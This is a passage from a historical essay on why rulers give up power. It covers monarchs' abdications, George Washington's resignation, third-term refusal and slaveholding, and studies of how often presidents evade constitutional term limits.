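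Abdications would be awkward to count in any case, because the dataset lists a monarch once for each state he ruled if those states kept separate institutions. Charles would therefore appear several times, and a careless researcher could count his one decision as several abdications.

The dataset is more useful for showing what a monarch risked by staying. Kokkonen and Sundell compare three ways of choosing the next ruler. Domestic opponents deposed about 35% of monarchs across all three systems. The rate was 16% under primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, 49% where an elite elected or selected the monarch, and 57% where the throne passed to the ruler's brothers before his sons. The gap between primogeniture and election shrank but did not disappear when they controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

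Their explanation is that a ruler is at risk whether or not he names an heir. If he has no clear heir, his supporters don't know who will reward them after his death, and they may start plotting early. But an heir he names gains from his removal. A young son can wait for the throne, while a brother or a general of similar age may die before the ruler does. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were at least four times as likely to have lost the throne to domestic opponents as monarchs succeeded by sons.

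Diocletian had appointed an experienced general, Galerius, as his heir and kept him waiting for twelve years. Lactantius's account of a quarrel between them is therefore plausible, even if he invented it. Charles V's heir was his much younger son, who would have inherited Spain and the Netherlands anyway, so Charles could probably have stayed until he died. That makes his decision to leave better evidence of what he wanted than Diocletian's is.

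The criminologist Manuel Eisner, whose work Kokkonen and Sundell discuss, studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22% of their deaths were violent, and about 15% were murders. The murder rate fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. A typical European king of Charles's time was much safer on the throne than a Roman emperor and could reasonably expect to die naturally while still king, which most monarchs seem to have preferred to abdicating.

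### Kings who wanted the throne back

Victor Amadeus II, Duke of Savoy and King of Sardinia, abdicated in September 1730 after ruling for more than half a century, and his son became King Charles Emmanuel III. Victor Amadeus retired to Chambéry with his new wife and expected regular reports on government business. Within a year he had decided that his son was incompetent, moved back near Turin and demanded his crown back. Charles Emmanuel had him arrested in September 1731. The old king died in confinement the following year.

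He had left freely, but he seems to have expected to keep supervising an obedient son. His attempt to return failed because the ministers and soldiers now obeyed the new king. A ruler who steps down completely may therefore be unable to reverse the decision. Maximian returned to power for a time only because his son had already started a rebellion and found him useful.

Philip V of Spain, by contrast, returned to the throne because his successor died. He suffered from severe depression and had privately vowed to abdicate several years before he gave the crown to his sixteen-year-old son, Louis I, in January 1724. Philip continued to influence the government from his palace at La Granja, and some contemporaries suspected that he was keeping himself free to claim the French throne if the young Louis XV died. Louis of Spain died of smallpox in August, after seven months as king. The next son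 was ten, and Philip's wife, Elisabeth Farnese, was eager to return, so Philip took back the crown in September.

Philip reigned for another 22 years after his return, not always willingly. In 1728 he secretly sent a note of abdication to the Council of Castile, and his wife had it retrieved before the council could act. This suggests that he still wanted to leave and that people who depended on his position would not let him, although the dates alone make his return look like a failure of resolve.

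### Japan's retired emperors

In Japan, abdication could increase a ruler's power. For much of the tenth and eleventh centuries, the Fujiwara family dominated the court by marrying their daughters to emperors and governing as regents for the sons of these marriages. An emperor also spent much of his time on ceremonies. Emperor Shirakawa escaped both constraints when he gave the throne to his seven-year-old son, Horikawa, around the start of 1087.

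As a retired emperor, Shirakawa set up his own household office, staffed it with men who owed their careers to him, and recruited his own guards. He influenced appointments and drew income from private estates. When his son Horikawa died in 1107, Shirakawa put his four-year-old grandson Toba on the throne, and in 1123 he replaced Toba with a great-grandson of about the same age. He dominated the court until he died in 1129, more than forty years after abdicating. Toba then did much the same. Historians call the system *insei*, or cloistered rule, because many of these retired emperors took Buddhist vows. They remained powerful until 1221, when the retired emperor Go-Toba fought the military government at Kamakura and lost.

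Nearly half of all Japanese emperors abdicated, a far higher share than among Roman emperors. In Shirakawa's time, an ambitious emperor could exercise more power after leaving the throne than while on it, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that Japanese emperors cared less about power.

### Abdications by ceremonial monarchs

Several monarchs have abdicated in recent years, including Beatrix of the Netherlands in 2013 and Margrethe II of Denmark in 2024. The Hindu noted that, for centuries, monarchs were far more likely to die of disease or violence than to hand over titles that carried real power. It quoted the Danish historian Lars Hovbakke Sørensen, who attributed the recent increase in abdications to longer lives, which leave countries with very old monarchs and ageing heirs.

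Longer lives probably matter, but so does the nature of the job. A modern Danish or Dutch monarch signs laws that elected politicians have written, opens buildings and receives ambassadors. Giving that up at 83 is an ordinary retirement. The monarch keeps a title, a home and the company of the family, and the same politicians go on governing. Abdicating may carry some legal risk. Albert II of Belgium lost his immunity when he abdicated in 2013, and a court later made him take a DNA test that proved he had fathered a daughter outside his marriage, but he was in no danger of being executed as a rival to the new king.

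These abdications show that people can give up status and a lifelong role, but they are poor evidence about giving up power, because the monarchs had almost none. The fourth king of Bhutan is a much more relevant case, because he was governing his country when he began planning his abdication.

Akihito of Japan abdicated in 2019 at 85, citing his age and declining health. It was the country's first abdication in two centuries, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Abdications in the modern age*. The law had no provision for an emperor to retire, and the constitution gives him no powers of government, so in 2016 Akihito could only hint at his wishes in a televised address. The following year, parliament passed a special law that allowed him, but no later emperor, to step down.

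## George Washington's two departures

Unlike Diocletian and Charles V, who handed power to men they had chosen, George Washington let Congress and the voters decide who would have power after him. In December 1783 he resigned command of the army that had won American independence, and in September 1796 he announced that he would not serve a third term as president. The two choices were very different, though people often treat them as a single proof of his character. In 1783 he could have tried to seize power but would probably have failed, whereas in 1796 he could easily have stayed in office, though the Constitution limited the powers of that office.

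### The unpaid army at Newburgh

The Continental Congress, which had appointed Washington commander in 1775, could not levy taxes. It had to ask the thirteen states for money, and they became less willing to send any after the British surrendered at Yorktown in October 1781. *A Crisis of Peace* (Head, 2026) describes how Congress had paid the army's officers irregularly for eight years, often in paper that soon lost nearly all its value. In 1780, after many officers had resigned, Congress promised the rest pensions that it had no money to fund. The officers worried that nobody would settle the debt once the war ended and they were no longer needed.

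The story that Washington refused a crown goes back to a letter that Lewis Nicola, a 65-year-old colonel, wrote to him on 22 May 1782. In *The Nicola Affair*, Haggard (2002) examined the letter itself, which most historians had not read, and found that Nicola never suggested overthrowing Congress. Nicola wanted Congress to give veterans land on the western frontier, where they could set up a separate state with a government something like Britain's. He hinted that Washington should lead it, preferably as king. Washington replied the same day that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations" than learning that such ideas existed in the army. Nicola wrote back three times in six days to apologise and explain himself. The exchange is good evidence that Washington disliked the idea of being king, but Nicola had no power to make him one.

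A more serious test came in March 1783. About 10,000 soldiers, most of the army, were in winter quarters near Newburgh, on the Hudson River. Their officers had petitioned Congress in December and were still waiting for a proper answer. On 10 March an anonymous letter went round the camp. Major John Armstrong had written it. He was an aide to General Horatio Gates, who had once hoped to replace Washington. Armstrong urged the officers to send Congress an ultimatum. They could refuse to lay down their arms until Congress paid them if peace came, or withdraw into the wilderness and leave the country to defend itself if the war went on.

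Washington banned the meeting that Armstrong had called and set another for 15 March. He implied that he would not attend, but he came and spoke. In his speech, *Address to the Officers of the Army*, he called Armstrong's proposals shocking and said that a moment's thought would show the "physical impossibility" of carrying out either. He promised to press the officers' case himself. When he tried to read them a congressman's letter, he had to stop to put on his spectacles, and remarked that he had gone grey and almost blind in his country's service. After he left, the officers voted to declare their confidence in Congress.

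Congress soon agreed to pay lump sums instead of the pensions. Head said in an interview for From the Desk's *George Washington and the Newburgh Conspiracy* that a general received $10,000 and a lieutenant $1,500. Congress paid in notes, which many officers sold for a fraction of their face value.

Historians disagree about how dangerous all this was. Haggard describes Richard Kohn's theory that politicians who wanted a stronger central government encouraged a real mutiny, then made sure it failed, to frighten Congress. Other historians think Gates's circle only wanted the officers' money and used extreme language to get it. Head doubts that there was a conspiracy at all. Whoever is right, Washington could have used the army for political pressure without attempting a coup. Alexander Hamilton, then a congressman, had written to him in February suggesting that he "guide the torrent" of discontent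 and perhaps bring some good out of it. Washington also wanted a stronger central government, but he replied in April that an army was a dangerous instrument to play with.

### Whether a seizure of power could have worked

In *The Greatest Moment in American History* (Journal of the American Revolution, 2013), the historian Thomas Fleming argues that Washington could have dispersed Congress and made himself king or president for life. Dispersing Congress would have been easy, since its delegates had fled Philadelphia for Princeton in June 1783 after a few hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded the building where they met. Fleming counts only twenty delegates present to accept Washington's resignation that December.

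Ruling the country afterwards would have been much harder. Congress was easy to push aside because it had so little power, and a general who took it over would have gained no revenue and no way to make the states obey. He would have needed food and money from thirteen states that had their own militias and whose citizens had just fought a war partly over taxes. The British had failed to control the same territory with more money and a large navy.

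He would also have needed soldiers. Head points out that most of the army were enlisted men who wanted to go home and had little interest in fighting for officers' pensions. They might have followed Washington further than they would have followed Armstrong or Gates, since he was much more popular. But he would have had to pay them, and he had no more money than Congress did.

Washington also had a much better chance of seizing power in March than in December. Congress began sending soldiers home on leave that summer, and most of the army had gone by the time he and two aides reached Congress in Annapolis, Maryland. His behaviour at Newburgh is better evidence of restraint than his more famous resignation, because he still had an angry army around him then.

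### The resignation at Annapolis

A committee that included Thomas Jefferson planned the ceremony for 23 December. Members of Congress stayed seated with their hats on when Washington entered, and took them off only briefly when he bowed. In his *Address to Congress on Resigning His Commission*, Washington described Congress as the body "under whose orders I have so long acted". James McHenry, a delegate who had served on his staff, wrote to his fiancée that the general's hand shook as he read and that the spectators all wept.

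Washington kept no office, had no part in choosing a successor and went home to Mount Vernon, his estate in Virginia. He was rich and admired, so leaving put him in no danger. He could easily have stayed on as commander for a few more months, but it would have been pointless. Trying to become a ruler would have risked starting a civil war and losing the reputation he had spent eight years building. His departure was voluntary, though he gave up far less than the "absolute power" Fleming credits him with, which he had never held and had little prospect of getting.

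Washington kept enormous prestige, and he wanted a stronger central government. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *George Washington Surrenders His Commission to Congress, 23 December 1783* (2025) records his toast at a dinner the night before he resigned: "Competent powers to Congress for general purposes." In 1787 he presided over the convention that wrote a new constitution, and in 1789 he became president with the vote of every elector. He had been out of public office for just over five years and returned with more legal authority than he had given up. He seems to have returned reluctantly, and there is no good evidence that he planned to in 1783.

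Washington is naturally compared with other commanders of victorious revolutionary armies. Oliver Cromwell in England, Napoleon in France, Jean-Jacques Dessalines in Haiti and Agustín de Iturbide in Mexico all took power, but José de San Martín gave up his rule in Peru in 1822 and went into exile in Europe. These are only the most famous cases, so they cannot give a reliable base rate, but they suggest that Washington's choice was unusual. Their opportunities also differed. Cromwell and Napoleon, for instance, took over governments that could already collect taxes nationwide.

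### What George III said

King George III supposedly said that if Washington resigned, he would be the greatest man in the world. *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"?* (Library of Congress, 2022) traces the remark to Benjamin West, an American painter who worked for the king in London. West told the story to at least two people who wrote it down, and their versions differ.

The famous version comes from the diary of Joseph Farington, another artist. According to Farington, the king asked West in the summer of 1782 what Washington would do if America became independent. West said he thought Washington would retire to private life, and the king made his remark. But Farington wrote this down on 28 December 1799, seventeen years after the conversation.

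Rufus King, the American minister in London, had recorded the other version in May 1797, soon after Washington left the presidency. In it, George III said that this second retirement, together with what had gone before, made Washington "the greatest character of the age". West also told King that Washington's first retirement, from the army, had affected George III, but that George III had said nothing to West about it.

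Both accounts could be true, since the king might have made a prediction in 1782 and kept quiet once it came true. Oddly, though, West apparently didn't mention the earlier and better remark to Rufus King. George III probably did say something admiring about Washington, but the evidence for his exact words, and for their connection with the resignation of 1783, is one man's memory at second hand.

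If the remark is genuine, it suggests how surprised a king was that a victorious general would go home. But George III knew little about the American army's pay or the mood in its camps, so his opinion is poor evidence of whether Washington could have kept power.

### Why Washington declined a third term

Washington had wanted to retire after one term. In 1792 he asked James Madison, then a congressman and a close adviser, to draft a farewell, but his friends persuaded him to stay. He returned to Madison's text in the spring of 1796 and added to it. This manuscript is the best evidence of his reasons for retiring. It is in the New York State Library, with a transcription titled *First Draft, George Washington's Farewell Address* (2025).

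One reason was his age. He was 64, had spent 45 years in public service by his own count, and felt the "increasing weight of years". Newspaper attacks also bothered him. In the part he wrote in 1796, he complained of the "virulent abuse" that some papers had printed to damage his reputation, and promised to pass over it in silence. He cared how his departure would look, too. He had stayed in 1792 partly because he feared people would blame his retirement on "political cowardice".

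In a passage from 1792, he also gave a "far more important" reason of principle, which was that "an early example of rotation" in so high an office might suit the republican spirit of the Constitution and people's ideas of liberty and safety. Madison chose the words, but Washington had suggested the point to him in a letter that May.

But Washington did not believe in a fixed limit. In April 1788, before he became president, he wrote to the Marquis de Lafayette, a French general who had served under him, that he saw "no propriety" in barring a man whom everyone thought most capable of serving in a great emergency (excerpted in Teaching American History's *Letter to Marquis de Lafayette*). He also saw no danger of a president keeping himself in office by intrigue unless the people had already become thoroughly corrupt. Washington could still think it healthy for the first president to leave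 office alive and by choice, without wanting to bind every later one.

Hamilton then rewrote the address. In the version published on 19 September 1796, which appears in *Transcription of the Final Manuscript of Washington's Farewell Address*, Washington still mentioned his age but left out the sentence about rotation and the complaint about the newspapers. Americans who later cited the address as a statement of the two-term principle were crediting it with an idea he had cut.

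His later letters also suggest that principle was only part of his motive. In the summer of 1799 Jonathan Trumbull, the governor of Connecticut, urged him to run again. Washington refused, writing that party feeling was now so strong that his opponents would vote for a broomstick if their side nominated it, and that people would accuse him of ambition and senility. He didn't say that two terms were enough for anyone. He seems to have been tired and protective of his reputation, and he thought leaving would be good for the country. It is impossible to say how much each motive mattered.

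Washington could have stayed. The Constitution set no limit on re-election, and the electors had chosen him unanimously twice. A treaty with Britain had made him less popular by 1796, but he would very probably have won. He didn't need to campaign, since, as he noted in the draft, silence alone would have implied that he was available. Staying would have meant four more years of work and abuse, but no risk to his life or property. This departure was therefore freer than the one in 1783, because he could have remained by doing nothing.

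The power Washington gave up was limited. As president, he shared power with Congress and the courts, and he would have had to win another election in 1800 to stay in office after a third term. He also kept some influence. When war with France threatened in 1798, President John Adams made him commander of the army again. Washington insisted on choosing his senior officers. When Adams tried to rank Hamilton below another general, Washington threatened to resign, and Adams gave way.

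Washington never returned to the presidency, and he died in December 1799. A third term would have run until March 1801, so he would have died in office. Americans might then have come to expect presidents to serve for life.

### From Washington's example to the Twenty-Second Amendment

Jefferson did more than Washington to turn two terms into a rule. In December 1807, during his second term, he told several state legislatures that unless law or practice ended a president's service, an office nominally held for four years would become one for life. He said he did not want to be the first to depart from Washington's example. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Terms and Tenure* describes the result as a self-imposed limit that presidents observed for over 140 years.

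Eight presidents completed two full terms before Franklin Roosevelt, and two of them tried for a third. Ulysses Grant considered running in 1876, although the House of Representatives had voted overwhelmingly the previous December that a third term would endanger free institutions. He tried again in 1880 and led the early ballots at the Republican convention, but lost to James Garfield on the 36th (Feinman, 2023, *Custom and Law Have Limited Most Presidents' Time in Office*). Corruption during his presidency probably hurt him as much as the two-term custom did. Woodrow Wilson hoped for the Democratic nomination in 1920, although a stroke had left him barely able to work.

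Theodore Roosevelt served seven and a half years, about three and a half of them finishing the term of the murdered William McKinley. When he won the 1904 election, he promised not to run again, and he soon regretted it. In 1912 he challenged his chosen successor, William Howard Taft, arguing that the two-term custom applied only to consecutive terms. During the campaign, a man who objected to third terms shot him in Milwaukee, but he survived. Roosevelt won 27.5% of the vote, more than Taft, but the split between them helped Woodrow Wilson win.

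These cases suggest that the custom depended heavily on other politicians. Every party contained people who wanted the presidency for themselves, and they could use Washington's name against a president who stayed too long. The custom failed in 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt accepted a third nomination just after Germany had conquered France. Voters re-elected him that year and again in 1944. Roosevelt was a popular and experienced leader in a crisis, which was very close to the exception Washington had described to Lafayette.

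Roosevelt died in April 1945, 82 days into his fourth term. Republicans won control of Congress the following year, and in 1947 they passed the Twenty-Second Amendment with the help of some Democrats, many of them southerners who had opposed Roosevelt. The states ratified it in 1951. It bars anyone from winning more than two presidential elections, though it exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. Its supporters appealed to Washington's example, but many were also retaliating against Roosevelt. By 2019 members of Congress had introduced 46 proposals to repeal the limit, according to the Congressional Research Service, and none had succeeded.

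### Washington as a slaveholder

As a general and president, Washington answered to Congress and worried about public opinion. He faced far fewer checks at Mount Vernon, where he could decide where enslaved people lived, how they worked and whether an overseer whipped them. His conduct there is evidence of how he used power over people who could not vote him out or easily leave.

Washington inherited ten enslaved people when he was eleven, and he held people in slavery until he died. In 1799 there were 317 enslaved people at Mount Vernon, of whom he owned 123. Another 153 belonged to the estate of his wife Martha's first husband, and he had rented most of the others from a neighbour.

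Washington left the presidency when no law required him to, but while in office he evaded a legal limit on his power over his own household. The government moved to Philadelphia in 1790, and the Washingtons brought several enslaved people with them. Under Pennsylvania law, slaves whose owners lived elsewhere could claim their freedom after six months in the state. Washington had them taken out of the state before then to restart the count, although a 1788 amendment had banned the practice. In April 1791 he told his secretary, Tobias Lear, to arrange this under a pretext that would deceive both the enslaved people and the public.

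Ona Judge, Martha's maid, escaped from the president's house on 21 May 1796, six days after Washington had sent Hamilton the draft of his farewell address. She was in her early twenties and had learned that Martha planned to give her to a granddaughter. She sailed to Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Washington had signed a law in 1793 that let owners recover fugitives by going before a judge. Instead, he had his treasury secretary write to Joseph Whipple, the customs collector in Portsmouth, asking him to send her back.

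Whipple spoke to Judge and reported that she would return if the Washingtons promised to free her when they died. Washington refused in November, writing that agreeing would reward disloyalty and make other enslaved people discontented. But he told Whipple not to use force if it might cause a riot. In 1799 Martha's nephew tried again to bring her back, but a senator's household warned her and she hid. She died in New Hampshire in 1848, still legally a slave.

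Washington's defenders point out that Judge belonged to the estate of Martha's first husband, so he could not simply grant her request. He could not legally free her, and he might have had to compensate the heirs for her loss. But he could have paid them and stopped pursuing her.

His will, signed in July 1799, is a better defence. In it he ordered that all the people he owned should go free after Martha's death, provided for the old and sick, and required his heirs to have the children taught to read and write. Jefferson and Madison did nothing comparable. Washington had privately turned against slavery by the 1780s, became unwilling to sell people against their wishes, and looked for ways to rent out his farms so that he could afford to free the people he owned. Many of them had married people from the Custis estate, and he wrote in the will that freeing only some of them earlier would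 have caused painful separations.

The separations were a real problem, but the will only postponed them. Virginia had allowed owners to free people without special permission since 1782, so Washington could have acted seventeen years earlier. He kept the labour of the people he enslaved for the rest of his life and left the cost of freeing them to his heirs. Martha freed them at the start of 1801, a little over a year after he died. Abigail Adams, who had visited her, wrote that Martha didn't feel safe among people who would gain their freedom when she died.

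One explanation for the contrast is that Washington limited his power mainly where other people could resist him or would admire him for it. Another is that he sincerely opposed military rule and monarchy but had grown up regarding slaves as property, and changed his mind slowly. The second explanation is more favorable to him and fits his letters of the 1780s. Even if it is right, he gave up his power over the people he owned only in his will, although he had given up political power while he could still use it.

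## Presidents who reach the end of their last permitted term

Unlike Washington, who could have stayed in office by doing nothing, most presidents today have to act to stay, because their constitutions set a date when they must leave. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) calculate that over 80% of the presidential and semi-presidential constitutions now in force limit how long a president can serve.

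Presidents who reach the end of their last permitted term are a much better comparison group than rulers famous for abdicating. They all face the same choice on a date known in advance, and researchers can count the forgettable ones who left as easily as the notorious ones who stayed. Term-limit evasion is an incumbent's attempt to keep power past that date.

### How many presidents try to stay

Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, looked for every date between 2000 and August 2018 on which a president's last permitted term ran out. They found 234 in 106 countries, and used news reports and earlier research to find out what each president had done before that date. A formal step, such as starting an amendment or a court case, counted as an attempt to stay. For vaguer plans, they asked whether the president had done anything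 concrete and whether the plan had caused unrest. They counted President Chiluba of Zambia, who pushed for an amendment and dropped it the day before it was due in parliament, but not President Lula of Brazil, who rejected his supporters' proposal for a third term.

About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the world's strongest democracies, about half tried. Of the 60 attempts, 40 succeeded. Every president who tried used a procedure that arguably allowed them to remain, and none simply ignored the constitution.

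Some authors cite a figure of 25% from the same study. Dixon and Landau, for example, compare the 60 attempts with all 234 dates. Versteeg and her co-authors get a third because they count only presidents "who reached the end of their term", as they put it in their summary for Defense One, *The World Is Experiencing a New Form of Autocracy* (2020). For 60 to be a third, there must have been about 180 of these presidents. The other 50 or so had probably lost an election, resigned, died or fallen to a coup before the limit applied.

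The smaller group is the right one to use, since a president who has already lost an election has no term limit to obey. But six of the 60 attempts would have benefited a former or future president, so the rate at which presidents tried to extend their own rule is about 30% rather than a third.

Earlier counts, which Dixon and Landau collect, vary by region and period. Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins found 89 attempts to get round term limits in 352 opportunities, in data going back to 1789. In Africa, Denis Tull and Claudia Simons found that 18 of the 39 presidents who had reached their limit by 2016 tried to get round it, and 15 of them succeeded. In established democracies, by contrast, leaders observe term limits with "remarkable frequency", as Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins write in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*.

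As of July 2026, at least 36 countries had a head of state who had changed the rules to stay in power or had benefited from such a change, according to the latest count for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom (Grothe and Vaughan, *Overstaying Their Welcome*, 2026). During 2025, the presidents of Chad, Djibouti, Cameroon, Guinea-Bissau and Côte d'Ivoire cleared the way to stay longer, as did President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador. A legislature full of Bukele's loyalists abolished term limits in July 2025, and by November 2026 he was seeking a third term (Dominican Republic Post, *El Salvador's Bukele seeks third term after constitution change*, 2026).

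The figure of 36 countries shows how widespread evasion is, but not how often presidents choose it. A count of people in office on one day includes too many who stayed, because they hold office for longer. Paul Biya, who has ruled Cameroon for over 40 years, would have appeared in every such count since he removed the limit in 2008, while a president who leaves after eight years appears only in counts taken during those years. Counting expiry dates, as Versteeg and colleagues do, gives too little weight to presidents who stayed, because one who abolishes the limit has no further expiry dates and is counted once however long he rules.

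### How presidents get round a limit

Versteeg and colleagues sorted the 60 attempts by their main method.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a placeholder president | 6 | 2 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

About 3.6 million people in Rwanda, which had some six million voters, signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. In 2015, more than 98% of voters approved a constitutional amendment that could keep him in office until 2034. Kagame waited until it had passed to announce that he would run, and then said, "I don't think that what we need is an eternal leader." It is hard to know how many signatures were sincere, since his party monitored households even in the countryside.

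Burundi limited presidents to two terms, but in 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza's party argued that his first term did not count because parliament, rather than voters, had elected him. The Constitutional Court agreed. Security forces killed dozens of people who protested against his third term. Alpha Condé of Guinea brought in a new constitution in 2020, claimed that it reset his term count, and won a third term. The army overthrew him the next year.

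José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola delayed a presidential election for a decade. His term was due to end in 2002, the year a long civil war finished, and he kept saying the country needed more time to prepare. By the time Angola voted in 2012, it had a new constitution that allowed him two more terms. He served one and retired in 2017.

### Putin and Medvedev

Vladimir Putin is the best-known president to have used a placeholder. When his second term as president of Russia ended in 2008, the constitution barred a third consecutive term but let a former president return after a gap. Putin endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, who had never run for office, and became his prime minister. Versteeg and colleagues write that Putin remained the more powerful of the two. In 2012 he returned to the presidency, whose term had by then been extended from four years to six. In 2020 he secured amendments that set a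 limit of two terms but did not count any he had already served, so he could stay until 2036.

Putin could probably have removed the term limit in 2008. He was popular, and within months of his departure parliament amended the constitution to lengthen the presidential term. He obeyed the limit, but he kept most of his power, as Trujillo had done in the Dominican Republic. The Archigos dataset lists Putin as Russia's leader throughout.

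Medvedev left office in 2012 although he could legally have run for a second term. As president he could legally have dismissed Putin, but he would have struggled to do so because Putin led the ruling party and had far more support among officials and the security services. Neither man's departure is good evidence of restraint, because Putin held most of the power throughout Medvedev's presidency.

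Handing the presidency to a chosen successor is risky for a president without Putin's advantages. In Guatemala, where the constitution bars an incumbent's close relatives from running, President Álvaro Colom's wife, Sandra Torres, divorced him in 2011 so that she could run to succeed him, but the courts still barred her. A successor may also stop cooperating once in office. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia backed his former defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, who then negotiated peace with the guerrillas Uribe had spent eight years fighting.

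Dixon and Landau nevertheless favour limits that let a president return after a gap. A president facing a permanent ban gets only an uncertain boost to his reputation for giving up power, so he has little reason to comply. Michelle Bachelet left office in 2010 because Chile banned consecutive terms, and voters elected her again for a term that began in 2014. Limits of this kind may well get more presidents out of office on time, but they also make each departure weaker evidence of restraint, since the president gives up less.

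### Who enforces the limit

Fifteen of the 20 failed attempts in the study by Versteeg and colleagues were constitutional amendments, and 12 of those failed because of resistance. Blaise Compaoré had ruled Burkina Faso since 1987 and had already evaded earlier term limits. In 2014 he seemed to have enough votes in parliament to do so again. Several prominent allies deserted him, tens of thousands of people protested, and a crowd burned down the parliament building. The army then made him resign.

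Presidents like Compaoré can easily misjudge their support, because people who fear a government often hide what they think of it. An attempt to change the constitution gives these people something specific to oppose on a known date, and a small protest may show them how many others agree.

Courts did much less to stop evasion. Only Colombia's Constitutional Court halted an attempt, when it prevented Uribe from running for a third term in 2010. Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped the president in 30% of the successful evasions. At least one case since the study is more encouraging. In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to delay the election of February 2024, but the Constitutional Council blocked him amid strong public opposition, and the country voted in March.

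A president's own allies can also stop him, as American politicians did when Ulysses Grant wanted a third term. In Indonesia, leading members of the governing coalition prevented President Joko Widodo from seeking one in 2024, according to Grothe and Vaughan. He still kept a family connection to power, because the Constitutional Court made an exception to the minimum age, which allowed his son to run for vice president.

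The rules for amending a constitution also affect a president's chances of evading a term limit. *Legalistic autocrats* (2025) examines whether it matters if two chambers of parliament vote on an amendment together or separately. Suppose a president needs a two-thirds majority to amend the limit and has the support of 150 of the 200 members of the lower house but only 20 of the 50 senators. He would win a joint vote with 68% but lose a separate vote in the Senate with 40%. *Protecting presidential term limits from aspiring autocrats* (2026) compares a wider range of institutions in low- and middle-income countries to identify which ones are critical.

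### What a president loses by leaving

In *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* (2010), the political scientist Alexander Baturo argues that whether presidents try to stay past their last permitted term depends on what they would lose by leaving. They would lose the office itself, which is worth more where the state controls much of the economy and corruption is common. They might also lose their wealth or go to prison. Given equally strong checks on their power, he expects presidents to try to stay when the office is lucrative and retirement is dangerous.

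Baturo tested this on elected presidents who governed between 1960 and 2005, leaving out military juntas, monarchies and one-party states. He compiled the term limits each president faced and combined them with data on constraints on the executive, human rights and how leaders left office. In his later book, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Term Limits*, he adds fieldwork and finds that the income available from office and concern about future immunity and status together determine whether a president tries to stay.

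The pattern is plausible, but the data have weaknesses. About 23% of the values were missing, mostly for earlier years and poorer countries, so Baturo had to estimate them. Corruption also affects opportunity, not just motive. A president who makes a fortune from office can use some of it to bribe legislators and judges, so corrupt presidents might evade limits more often even if they were no keener to stay than others. Baturo does find that opportunity matters. *Render unto Caesar Just a Little Bit Longer* (Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt 2021) reports his conclusion that presidents who dominate their party, the legislature and the courts can easily get round limits.

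Some presidents who left had good reason to fear prosecution. Chiluba left office in Zambia in 2002, after failing to change the constitution, and soon faced corruption charges. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania stepped down in 2019, although members of his party had petitioned to remove the term limit, and an old ally succeeded him. In 2023 a court sentenced Abdel Aziz to five years in prison for illicit enrichment, and an appeal court later raised this to fifteen. Punishing a corrupt former president may make other presidents less willing to leave.

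Presidents who stay can also keep power for a long time. Using data on leaders from 1875 to 2015, Maboudi and colleagues found that those who removed term limits lasted about ten years in office, while those who changed their constitutions without removing limits lasted about two. Part of this gap is not due to removing limits, since a leader has to survive for some time before he can remove one, and strong leaders find it easier to do so. But removing limits was still associated with an over 40% lower risk of losing office after adjustment for several other factors, including how far leaders had already consolidated power.

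### The Mo Ibrahim Prize

If presidents stay in office because of what they would lose by leaving, a large enough reward might persuade some of them to go. In 2006 Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese-born telecoms businessman, created a prize for former African leaders that offered $5 million over ten years, then $200,000 a year for life. To qualify, a leader must have been democratically elected, served only the constitutional term and left office within the previous three years. A committee must also judge that the leader governed exceptionally well.

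The committee found a winner in only six of the first fourteen annual rounds, from 2007 to 2020. The six were Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, Festus Mogae of Botswana, Pedro Pires of Cape Verde, Hifikepunye Pohamba of Namibia, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger.

There is little evidence that the Ibrahim Prize changed anyone's decision. Chissano left in early 2005, before the prize existed, although the constitution would have allowed him to run again. Botswana and Cape Verde already had presidents who left on time. Issoufou's exit was more remarkable, because an earlier president of Niger, Mamadou Tandja, had tried to stay past his term in 2009 and lost power in a coup. Issoufou may have valued the prize, but Tandja's fall was also a warning to him. His exit did not secure democracy in Niger, since soldiers overthrew his elected successor in 2023.

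The prize is also poorly suited to the presidents most likely to stay in office. A ruler who has stolen hundreds of millions would have little use for another $5 million, and he could not win it because the committee rewards good government. He needs protection from prosecution, which a private foundation can't provide. The prize could still influence an honest president who is undecided and worried about money or status in retirement.

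### Compliance and character

About two-thirds of presidents who reach the limit leave without trying to stay, but many of them may have wanted to stay. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who left in 2001, later admitted that he had wanted to stay past his limit but had not tried because he knew he would fail. Donald Trump said in August 2026 that he would love to run for a third term but that the Constitution prevents it (Rediff, *I'd love to run for 3rd term but*, 2026), and he repeated this in November (PanAm Post, *Trump quiere un tercer mandato en 2028*, 2026). Changing the limit would require approval from three-quarters of the states. If he leaves on schedule, his departure will be poor evidence of whether he would give up power he could keep.

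Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine is harder to judge. The country's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2003 that he could run again, but he chose not to. He later said he had ruled out a third term from the beginning because he was "a realist" and did not want Ukraine to become a pariah. He was also very unpopular by the end of his second term and would probably have lost a fair election.

We cannot tell from the overall figures whether presidents who leave chose to go or were too weak to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of presidents try to stay. It may be that only half had a realistic chance and all of them tried, so none showed restraint, or that nearly all had a chance and half of them turned it down. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but calculation seems to play a large part. Two-thirds of attempts succeed, which suggests that presidents mostly try when the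 odds are good. All 16 presidents in the study who proposed abolishing the limit got their way, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the most powerful presidents ask for the most.

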